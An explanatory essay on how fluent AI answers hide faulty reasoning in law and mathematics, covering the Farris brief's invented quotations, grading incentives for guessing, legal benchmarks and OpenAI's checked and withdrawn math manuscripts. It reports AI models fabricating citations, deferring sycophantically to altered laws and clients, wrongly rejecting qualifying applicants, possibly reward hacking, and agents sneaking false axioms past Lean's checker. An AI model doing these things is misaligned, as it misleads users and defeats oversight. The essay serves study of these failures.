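# Finding faulty reasoning in fluent AI answers in law, science and education

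## What a fluent but faulty argument is

Large language models learn statistical patterns from very large collections of text and write prose on request. Lawyers use them to draft briefs, researchers to work through proofs and summarise studies, and teachers to explain problems and mark essays. Much of what the models write is argument, in which claims serve as reasons for a conclusion. The prose is nearly always grammatical and well ordered, even when the argument is bad. *Hallucination* is the usual name for content that a model presents as fact or as reasoned but that is false or unsupported by its sources. A fault in an argument can be in a premise, a citation or the step from one claim to the next, and a check that finds one of these will often miss the others.

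### United States v. Farris

John Farris pleaded guilty in a federal drug-trafficking case in Kentucky, and the trial judge raised his sentencing level by two steps because of his leadership role. Farris appealed this increase, called a role enhancement. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears cases from Kentucky, describes the appeal in *United States v. Farris* (2026). Farris's court-appointed lawyer had a staff member upload the trial documents to CoCounsel, the AI platform of the legal database Westlaw, which produced a first draft of the brief. The lawyer worked on the draft for six hours and then filed it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1572* (2026) gives the filing date as 21 October 2025. The lawyer prepared the reply brief in the same way.

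The judges first noticed the file's name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that appear nowhere in the authorities the lawyer cited for them. The authorities exist. One is the official commentary to the sentencing guidelines, and the other two are earlier decisions of the same court, *Washington* (2013) and *Anthony* (2002). The court in *Washington* had upheld a role enhancement, but the lawyer wrote in the brief that it had reversed the enhancement because merely facilitating an offence was not enough. In *Anthony* the court did throw out an enhancement, but over a question of counting method that had no bearing on Farris. The defendant in *Anthony* had also conceded directing and supervising others, contrary to the invented quotation.

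The court refused to pay the lawyer for the appeal, removed him from the case, sent its opinion to the disciplinary authorities and ordered new briefs. It wrote that citing real cases did not absolve him.

Here is the argument from *Washington*, with the parts that the lawyer left to the reader filled in:

1. In *Washington*, the court reversed a role enhancement because the defendant had only facilitated the offence, without authority over decisions.
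2. Farris, too, only facilitated the offence.
3. The court must decide like cases alike.
4. Therefore the court must reverse Farris's enhancement.

Line 4 follows from the first three lines, but line 1 is false, and a reader can only discover this by reading *Washington*. The false premise does not settle the case against Farris, because the court left the merits of the appeal undecided and new counsel may still reach line 4 by a different argument.

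### Kinds of failure

Compare a shorter argument, about a contract:

1. Contracts made under duress are voidable (the wronged party may cancel them).
2. This contract is voidable.
3. Therefore this contract was made under duress.

Both premises can be true here and the conclusion false, because the law also lets people cancel contracts for other reasons, such as fraud. Checking sources won't reveal the error, because it is in the step from the premises to the conclusion, not in the premises themselves. Swapping lines 2 and 3 makes the argument valid without changing its words or grammar: contracts made under duress are voidable, this one was made under duress, so it is voidable.

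Logicians call an inference *valid* when its conclusion must be true if its premises are true. An argument is *sound* when all its inferences are valid and all its premises are true. The Farris argument is valid but unsound. The duress argument is invalid, so it would be unsound even if all its premises were true.

Line 1 of the Farris argument is also a *misgrounded claim*, meaning that it cites a real source that does not support it. Misgrounding comes in degrees. The use of *Washington* got the outcome of the case backwards, which a reader could discover by checking the last page. The use of *Anthony* got the outcome right but the reason wrong, so a reader who checked only whether the court had ruled for the defendant would have missed the error.

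A *missing step* is a premise or inference that the conclusion needs but the text leaves out. Line 3 of the Farris argument is one, but omitting it does no harm because every American judge already accepts it. Suppose instead that a memo on the contract read: "The supplier threatened to stop deliveries, so the contract is voidable." The unstated premise is that such a threat amounts to duress, which is probably what the parties are disputing. Missing steps are hard to catch because good writers often leave out obvious steps, so a checker has to judge whether a missing step is obvious or contested.

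A *contradiction* is a pair of claims that cannot both be true. If the memo included a finding of duress after stating that the buyer signed freely and under no pressure, at least one of those statements would be false, but the checker couldn't tell which from the contradiction alone.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, similarly distinguishes between unsupported premises, invalid inferences and answers that contradict the visible reasoning. It also tracks what happens to an error afterwards, since a false claim in the second step of a long argument may be a premise of the ninth. The survey separates these faults because they need different repairs. An unsupported premise needs evidence, an invalid step needs new reasoning, and a reused error means revisiting everything that depends on it. Checking only the final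 answer doesn't show which repair is needed, and it misses correct answers that rest on bad reasoning.

### How a model writes an argument

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers so that real text gets a high probability. In *post-training*, the developer adjusts them again, first on examples of good answers and then, in most systems, by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

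Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, a series of intermediate steps before or alongside the answer. They generate these steps token by token, as they do the answer, and the steps become part of the text from which the answer follows. This can help a great deal. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes traces, spelled the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. However, Yu and colleagues caution that a trace need not be a transcript of the computation behind the answer. The problem of *faithfulness* is whether the stated reasons are the ones that determined the result.

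Good prose is weak evidence of good reasoning, partly because of what models can learn from training data. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain that recurring regularities such as grammar, spelling and politeness are easy to learn and produce few errors, while isolated facts, which follow no pattern, produce many. A legal citation contains both. The way a lawyer introduces a holding, opens a quotation and gives the volume and page is a pattern with countless examples, but what a particular judge wrote on page 985 of volume 715 is a single fact. A model can get the pattern right every time and still get the fact wrong, and the result looks the same as a correct citation.

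Validity is no easier to judge from the surface of the text, as the two versions of the duress argument show. Models often write valid arguments, but their invalid ones read equally well, so fluency does not help readers tell them apart. Readers are used to trusting fluent writing because human authors usually have to study a subject such as sentencing law to write smoothly about it, but fluency is not a reason to trust a model's argument.

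### Why models guess

None of this explains why a model that lacks a fact outputs an invented one instead of "I don't know". The best-known explanation comes from Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. It has two parts, one for each stage of training.

The first half is a theorem about pretraining. Divide all plausible statements into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now imagine a test in which half the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are random errors, and the task is to sort them. Any language model can take this test: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The researchers prove that

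err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is its error rate on the sorting test ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). δ, which ordinary pretraining keeps small, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the data. A model that cannot tell true from false in some area will generate falsehoods there, at roughly twice its error rate on the sorting test. Birthdays are the standard example. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and nothing about the person predicts which is right. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even when the data contain no mistakes.

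The theory fits references to publications less well. Books and articles tend to be mentioned several times, so the theory implies only a low minimum error rate for them, yet invented references are among the most familiar hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is simply worse at storing titles than a database.

The theorem covers only pretrained models. Post-training could in principle teach a model to *abstain*, that is, to output "I don't know" or similar. Kalai and colleagues argue that this has not happened more because developers select and tune models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and most benchmarks, like many school exams, give no marks for a blank answer. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit that could be lower than the mark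 for a fair answer containing invented facts.

If p is the probability that the model's best answer is right, then under right-or-wrong grading, answering has an expected score of p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p, and abstaining scores 0. Guessing is therefore the better policy whenever p is above zero. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, the expected score of answering is p − L(1 − p), which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

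| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Answer only if p is above | Expected score of answering at p = 0.3 | Expected score of answering at p = 0.8 | Score of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 | 0 |

(The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. Its own formula gives 3, the figure in the *Nature* version.)

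The choice of grading method changes which of two OpenAI models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, Kalai and colleagues found that o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, but with a penalty of one point per error, it scores −56.2 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini scores −4.8. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first run reflected its abstentions and not a lack of knowledge.

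The argument is about short questions with one right answer, and it applies only partly to longer arguments. It fits false premises best. When a draft needs a precedent, the model can guess or leave a blank, much as on an exam question, but a brief has no obvious place for a blank. The Farris opinion does not establish why CoCounsel produced its quotations. For invalid steps, the nearest parallel is grading only the final answer, which gives full marks to a correct result however the model reached it.

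Experiments that change the reward during training support the idea that the way models are graded affects how often they guess. *KARL* (2026) reports that right-or-wrong rewards improved accuracy but eliminated abstention. With fixed rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, models often ended up abstaining on every question. A balance seems possible, since in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), moderate rewards for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

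The evidence that reward causes models to invent citations is suggestive but incomplete. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on US case law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, some only pretrained and others at various stages of post-training. The rate of fabrication was 4.8% in the pretrained versions and 56.7% in the post-trained ones. Asking for citations raised fabrication in post-trained models by 47.8 percentage points more than in pretrained ones, and a control prompt that asked only for a longer answer did not account for the effect. But the rise was not steepest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, as Naboulsi had predicted it would be. Models that had learned to follow instructions, including the instruction to cite something, could have produced the same results. The study did not change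 any rewards, and it concludes that reward is "possibly, but not proven" to be the cause.

If grading is the problem, one remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. Kalai and colleagues tried this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

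In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues told models they would lose up to 100 points for an error. At the maximum penalty, answering makes sense only above 99% confidence, yet the models answered almost everything, with stated confidence far below that. When the researchers instead used the stated confidence and the penalty to decide when each model should answer, scores improved for every model they tested on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The models' stated confidence was therefore usable, but they did not act on it when the penalty changed. This is compatible with *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which found that GPT-4o abstained more when its internal confidence was lower. Confidence affects whether a model answers much more than the penalty for an error does, at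 least when the penalty appears only in the prompt.

Training can make a model follow a stated confidence target more closely. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) worked out why earlier attempts to teach one model to follow a range of targets had failed. The usual method samples several answers to each question and divides their rewards by the spread within the group. If a group contains only right and wrong answers, with no abstentions, this division yields the same numbers whether an error loses 1 point or 9, so the size of the penalty has no effect on training. The researchers removed the division and reduced the largest penalties to keep training stable. As the target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%, their small model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from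 about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% the prompt asked for.

### How to measure a detector

Because models keep guessing, someone has to check their output, often with a *verifier*, which is any tool or model that judges whether a claim, a step or a whole argument is correct. Five measures describe how well a verifier performs. Suppose a stack of briefs contains 100 citations, 10 of them wrong, and a verifier flags 17 citations, 8 of them wrong and 9 correct.

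The *base rate* is the share of items that are wrong before any checking, here 10 in 100, or 10%. *Recall* is the share of wrong items that the verifier flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of correct items that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are wrong, here 8 of 17, or 47%. It would be lower if fewer of the citations had been wrong.

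Many verifiers give each item a score instead of a yes or no, and the user decides how high a score must be to flag an item. *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen error scores higher than a randomly chosen correct item. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect verifier gets 1. If two wrong citations score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the wrong citation scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

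A score can have a good AUROC and still miss many errors, because AUROC measures how well the score ranks cases and ignores where the cut-off falls. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, scored questions by how strongly a model leaned towards starting an answer rather than an "I don't know". Across ten models and three sets of questions, this score separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811. At the natural cut-off, where the lean changes direction, 27% of the unanswerable questions still fell on the side of answering.

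## How AI models go wrong in legal reasoning

To answer most legal questions, a lawyer finds the rule, checks whether the facts meet its conditions, applies any exceptions and states the result. The Farris brief went wrong at the first step, because the court in *Washington* had decided the opposite of what the lawyer wrote. Courts now see many failures of this kind. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a database of more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material. Errors in the later steps are harder to spot, because no database records whether a rule fits a client's facts.

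### Exceptions to exceptions

Many rules have exceptions, and some exceptions have exceptions of their own. To test whether models can follow such a chain, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, used an imaginary statute on certifying spacecraft crews. Slightly simplified, its rule on flight readiness is:

1. An applicant must have 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
2. Applicants aged 60 or over do not have to meet line 1.
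3. Line 2 does not apply to orbital missions.
4. Applicants with at least 1,000 flight hours never have to meet line 1.

Suppose an applicant for an orbital mission is 62 and has 300 flight hours and no licence. She does not meet the requirement in line 1. Line 2 exempts her because of her age, but line 3 removes that exemption for orbital missions, so she does not qualify. A model that drops line 3 reaches the opposite result with a fluent argument: the Act exempts applicants over 60, she is 62, so she is exempt. The inference is valid, but the first premise leaves out the condition that the mission must not be orbital.

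If the same applicant had 1,200 hours, she would qualify under line 4, but a model that stopped at line 3 would wrongly reject her. An applicant qualifies if A or (B and not C) or D is true, where A means she meets line 1, B means she is 60 or over, C means the mission is orbital and D means she has 1,000 hours.

Simpson and colleagues wrote 225 scenarios. Of these, 68 use the spacecraft statute, 58 use an insurance policy with an even longer chain of exceptions, and 99 concern two real requirements for British citizenship. They tested eight OpenAI and Anthropic models, though few of the models took every part. Each model received the full legal text and a list of the facts, so it had nothing to look up. The strongest models got every citizenship scenario right. Those scenarios offer several routes to the same result but no long chains. The spacecraft scenarios were harder:

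| Model | Correct in March 2026 (of 68) | Correct in April 2026 (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 | – |

In March, every error was a wrongful refusal. In one scenario, a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence qualified under line 4, but Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three runs, as if the exemption for experienced pilots depended on age. When Opus 4.6 was then run ten times on each of the seven scenarios it had failed, it got all 70 answers wrong, so asking again or taking a majority vote would not have exposed the mistake. Prompting the model to consider each exemption separately cut wrongful refusals from seven to four, but also led it to approve 20 applicants who did not qualify.

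By April most of these failures had disappeared, although the model names and the prompt were the same and the developers had announced no new version. GPT-5.4, which had missed two of the insurance scenarios in March, got all of them right. Simpson and colleagues responded with 20 harder insurance scenarios, on which four model set-ups scored between 18 and 20. Three of the four failed the same scenario. The claim failed an early condition, so a later clause extending cover for large projects never applied, but these three approved the claim anyway. GPT-5.4 got this scenario right only with a setting that made it reason before answering.

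Long exception chains were therefore a weakness in early 2026, even with the law in the prompt, but the strongest models have mostly overcome it on these tests. There are also reasons to treat the original failure rates with care. The researchers work for Aethis, a company developing a rule engine as an alternative to language models, and they wrote most of the scenarios themselves, some after seeing where models failed. They have withdrawn one earlier result they could not reproduce and corrected another after finding that their software had cut off some replies. The change between March and April may matter more to a law firm than the failure rates do, because it means a test of a model can go out of date within weeks without notice.

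### Right conclusions with missing steps

*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded conclusions and reasoning separately, whereas yes-or-no scenarios test only the conclusion. It has 850 questions on Chinese law, most of them case analyses, and legal experts wrote about 12,500 marking criteria. The 24 models tested date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

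In one example, a couple divorced on paper to qualify to buy a home, went on living together and later disputed a lottery win. The model correctly concluded that the two owned the winnings in equal shares. But it left out the reason for the divorce, considered only fraud when discussing a disputed receipt although mistake was also an issue, and omitted a required article of the Civil Code. A grading model gave the answer 76.5 marks out of 80 without the experts' criteria and 49 with them.

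The same gap appears across the benchmark's case analyses, where all 24 models scored higher on conclusions than on reasoning, and lowest on citing the right statutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the best average, earned 70% of the marks for conclusions, 65% for reasoning and 54% for statutes. GPT-5.2 earned 70%, 60% and 49%. Some of the gap may come from stricter criteria for reasoning than for conclusions, but it fits what Shi and colleagues found when they read low-scoring answers from six models. All six models omitted core statutes, and all but Claude 4.5 made logical jumps and left out steps. The researchers recorded only whether each fault occurred, not how often.

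The grader, Gemini 3 Pro, also graded its own answers. Its marks for case analyses correlated well with those of human experts (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). But it had a list of the steps each answer needed, while someone checking an ordinary legal memo must work out what is missing without one.

### Finding an error and fixing it

A model that argues badly might still be useful for checking other people's arguments. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with *planted errors*, which researchers put into a text to see whether a checker finds them. The benchmark has 8,700 real Chinese criminal judgments, some of which the researchers altered, for example by dropping a charge, setting a prison term outside the legal range or miscalculating a fine. Fourteen models had to say whether a judgment contained an error, name its type and, once told the type, correct it.

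| Model | Detecting an error (accuracy) | Naming its type (accuracy) | Correcting it (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 92.3% | 93.9% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0% | 94.8% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4% | 89.4% | 50.9% |

Every row shows a steep drop at the last step. A model can notice that a sentence looks wrong for the offence without being able to work out the right one. Fines were the hardest to check, especially those set as a multiple of the money involved. On a sample of 150 judgments, human annotators detected errors about as well as Qwen3-Max but were clearly better at correcting them.

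When Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-Max the sound reasoning from the original judgment alongside the altered result, it detected errors with 97.1% accuracy. Adding the text of the relevant statutes lowered its accuracy slightly, to 95.8%. As in the spacecraft scenarios, having the law in the prompt did not ensure that the model used it well. The planted errors concern charges and numbers in cases with one defendant, so the results do not show how well the same models would find a misread precedent in a brief.

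### When the supplied law is wrong

*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on altered legal texts, whereas the texts discussed so far were genuine. The researchers used a model to write 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU legislation affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. Seven models answered the questions with no documents, with the correct documents and with documents that a model had rewritten to mislead. The rewritten documents changed details such as dates, the scope of an exception or which act took priority, but did not state a wrong answer outright. The prompt allowed the models to disregard any text that seemed misleading.

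| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the altered texts steered most of the models towards particular wrong answers. Altering only a fifth of the passages was enough to lower GPT-OSS 20B's score from 88.4% with correct documents to 35.7%.

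A lawyer given a doctored regulation would probably also get the answer wrong, so the bad source explains some of the errors. But Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 70.5% of the questions correctly from memory and only 14.0% with the altered texts, so it must have switched from a right answer to a wrong one on at least 56% of them. Molfetta and colleagues call this tendency to defer *sycophancy* and argue that it is worse in law than in medicine, where GPT-OSS 120B still scored 54.8% with altered texts. Gemini doesn't fit that pattern, since it fell to 18.8% on the medical questions too. The other models in the study are small or openly available, and none is a leading model of 2026.

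Models can defer to clients as well as to documents. In *PLAWBENCH*'s drafting tasks, Shi and colleagues found that models, particularly DeepSeek and Kimi, wrote claims for clients who had no right to sue, or addressed claims to the wrong court, without pointing out the problem.

### Commercial legal research tools

Legal publishers try to prevent false answers with *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a program searches a database and gives the model the results to write from. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested such promises in *Hallucination-Free?* with just over 200 legal questions. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

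LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the test questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a judge who never existed, it named a real case by a different judge. The link worked, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the advertised sense, but the case did not support the claim. In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented a rule as good law and cited the case that had overruled it.

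Both companies disputed the study. Thomson Reuters said its unpublished internal tests showed a lower rate. The first version of the study also tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's main AI research tool, which was a real weakness. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the main tool. The company then granted access, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated the most of the three. The study's age is a stronger objection today. The researchers finished their main evaluation in April 2024, LexisNexis released a new version soon afterwards, and both companies have since launched other products, including the August 2025 version of CoCounsel.

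There have been few later independent tests. In October 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers on 200 questions about US law. According to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), all four products beat the lawyers and scored within four points of one another, so the specialist tools had little advantage over a general chatbot. The results don't include the market leaders. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then kept its scores private. When vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published results look better than the market as a whole.

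*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, March 2026) is the newest test that includes the two big publishers. It tested their tools for comparing state laws on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the 50 US states. Westlaw AI was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%, while answering yes to every question would have scored about 50%. Westlaw AI found 91% of the provisions in the answer key, but half of its yes answers were wrong. For example, when asked whether Alaska can deduct food stamp overpayments from unemployment benefits, it answered yes and cited unrelated sections of the law. Lexis+ AI erred in the opposite direction, missing 71% of the provisions.

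These scores may be somewhat too low. The answer key came from a survey by government lawyers, who had missed some provisions. Afane and colleagues corrected for this only when scoring their own research tool, whose score rose from 83% to 92%. Westlaw AI also limited questions to 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut the background they gave it.

Westlaw's scores of 42% in 2024 and 58% in 2026 do not show that it improved, because the questions and the products were different. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem across the field, where each study tests a few tools on one task at one time. Independent testing has not yet shown whether the leading commercial products hallucinate less than they did in 2024.

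### Where current models stand

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 legal research questions, with tools to search the web and a case-law database. An answer counted as fully correct only if it met every criterion that practising lawyers had set and all its sources checked out. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest share of fully correct answers, at 42.9%, followed by GPT-5.5 at 40.0%. Both earned more than 80% of the available marks, so a typical answer was mostly right but lacked something it needed.

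A citation checker would have caught few of these failures. Only 4.3% of all runs met every legal criterion and failed on sources alone. Far more often, the answer left out a controlling authority, a statute or part of the legal conclusion. Models did worst when they had to reconcile multiple or conflicting authorities. Only 20.4% of those answers were fully correct, compared with 29.9% of the rest.

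Models have improved since. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that the rate of fully correct answers on Vals AI's leaderboard for this benchmark rose from 48% in July to 55% in October. On a benchmark of client matters from the legal AI company Harvey, it rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. None of the studies of exceptions, missing steps, planted errors or altered documents included the models that now lead these rankings, so the failure rates they report are probably too high for today's best systems, by an amount that depends on the task. On LegalBench, a collection of mostly short legal reasoning tasks, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* put Claude Fable 5 first in October 2026 with 88.6%. On LegalReasonBench, which also uses whole client matters, no model had met every criterion on any matter.

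## How AI models go wrong in scientific and mathematical reasoning

One false step in a mathematical proof leaves the theorem unproved until someone repairs it, whereas a legal answer can leave out an authority and still be mostly right. AI models have nevertheless become very good at proofs. In August 2026 an OpenAI model found all ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, using about $2,000 worth of tokens. It then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI's mathematicians also directed 10,000 AI agents that found a singularity in the Navier-Stokes equations, a case in which these equations, which describe how fluids flow, break down. That resolved one of the six remaining Millennium Prize problems, as Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, a weekly column in *Quanta Magazine*.

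The same kinds of model also write proofs in ordinary prose and analyse data. When nobody checks that work, errors still get through.

### One wrong sign, three papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model on the code-sharing site GitHub. They present full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. One manuscript proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely any fast algorithm can approximate the best solution to many hard problems.

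The manuscripts had not all been checked in the same way. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, lists Lean versions of the Unique Games proof and others. It also quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that by 7 October Lean checks covered 300 of the 719 manuscripts then remaining, or about 42%. *The Industrialization of Noise*, by the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026), gives a lower figure of 162. OpenAI kept adding Lean versions, which may explain the difference, but on either count most of the manuscripts had no machine check. OpenAI's announcement does not describe how anyone checked the others.

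OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, leaving 719. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces the withdrawals to a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

Such an error can spread to later papers. Suppose paper A builds a mathematical object by making two quantities cancel, so that 4 − 4 = 0. If the minus sign should be a plus, the sum is 8 and the object does not exist. Papers B and C both start from that object. Every step in B may follow from the one before, so a reader who checks only B will find nothing wrong, but B's conclusions fail because the object does not exist. Like the argument from *Washington* in the Farris brief, B is valid but unsound because of a fault in a source it cites. Anyone who finds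 an error in A therefore has to look for every paper that builds on it.

OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. The Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), lists repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an outdated citation among the changes. It also cites an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company corrects errors where it can and withdraws a paper when it cannot. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 papers released, and the 14 revisions are another 2%. These figures are minimums rather than error rates, because nobody can read 722 research papers in a day. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

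*Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to work out how quickly a random sequence of rotations becomes thoroughly mixed. Finding and organising the proof took about three days of intensive work with the model, and repairing defects took about one more. Along the way, the author had to remove "false strengthenings", claims that go further than the truth, after finding counterexamples. A false strengthening is easy to miss in prose because it may differ from the true claim by a single word, such as "every" in place of "almost every". The author also had AI systems audit the proof, but treated a pass as a reason to check further and posted the paper as a preliminary report that still needed a human audit.

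### What a computer-checked proof settles

DeMillo and Lipton object to the whole enterprise, including the machine-checked part. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes reliable through a social process in which mathematicians read, criticise, simplify and use it. DeMillo and Lipton now call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution", because producing a proof takes almost no effort while the attention of human readers remains scarce. Their three arguments against relying on Lean concern the definitions, the checker and the usefulness of a proof that nobody reads.

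Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to write the theorem in a formal language, and the formal version may differ from the problem mathematicians had in mind. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid with flat faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had pictured solids without holes or cavities, but in 1750 mathematicians did not have the concepts to state that condition, and they took another hundred years to work out the right definition. A model that misreads a condition while writing its Lean definitions can produce a valid proof of a different or trivial theorem.

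This objection is correct. Lean checks a proof against the formal statement but cannot check whether that statement matches what was meant, so a person who understands the problem must still read the definitions. That is much less work than reading the proof, though DeMillo and Lipton report that mathematicians have had to spend days on the definitions in OpenAI's release.

The checker is also software, so it can have bugs. DeMillo and Lipton describe a "summer of soundness bugs" in 2026, when AI agents found ways to get false axioms past Lean's safeguards. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof, accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Nanoda, an independent checker that missed the same kinds of errors, accepted it too. If a false result enters a shared library, any later proof that uses it may be worthless.

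The bugs are a real weakness, but DeMillo and Lipton overstate what a reader must take on trust. They include the model's reasoning when it generated the proof, but a checker does not depend on that reasoning, just as anyone can check a completed sudoku without knowing how the player solved it. The reader of a Lean proof has to trust the formal statement, the checker and the system that runs it. Developers can also fix a bug in the checker once and then recheck every old proof, which is not possible with the habits of human referees.

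Their last objection is that an unreadable proof is of little use even if it is correct. Readers learn only whether it has been verified, and students learn no technique they could apply elsewhere. This is a serious loss for a mathematician who wants to understand why a theorem is true, but it matters much less to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

DeMillo and Lipton predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. This has already turned out to be wrong, since the Unique Games Conjecture is an interesting theorem and its proof has a Lean version. They also treat the withdrawals as evidence that automated proof is fragile. But Lean rejects a step that a wrong sign has made invalid, so the withdrawals are a better argument for checking more of the manuscripts by machine than for checking fewer.

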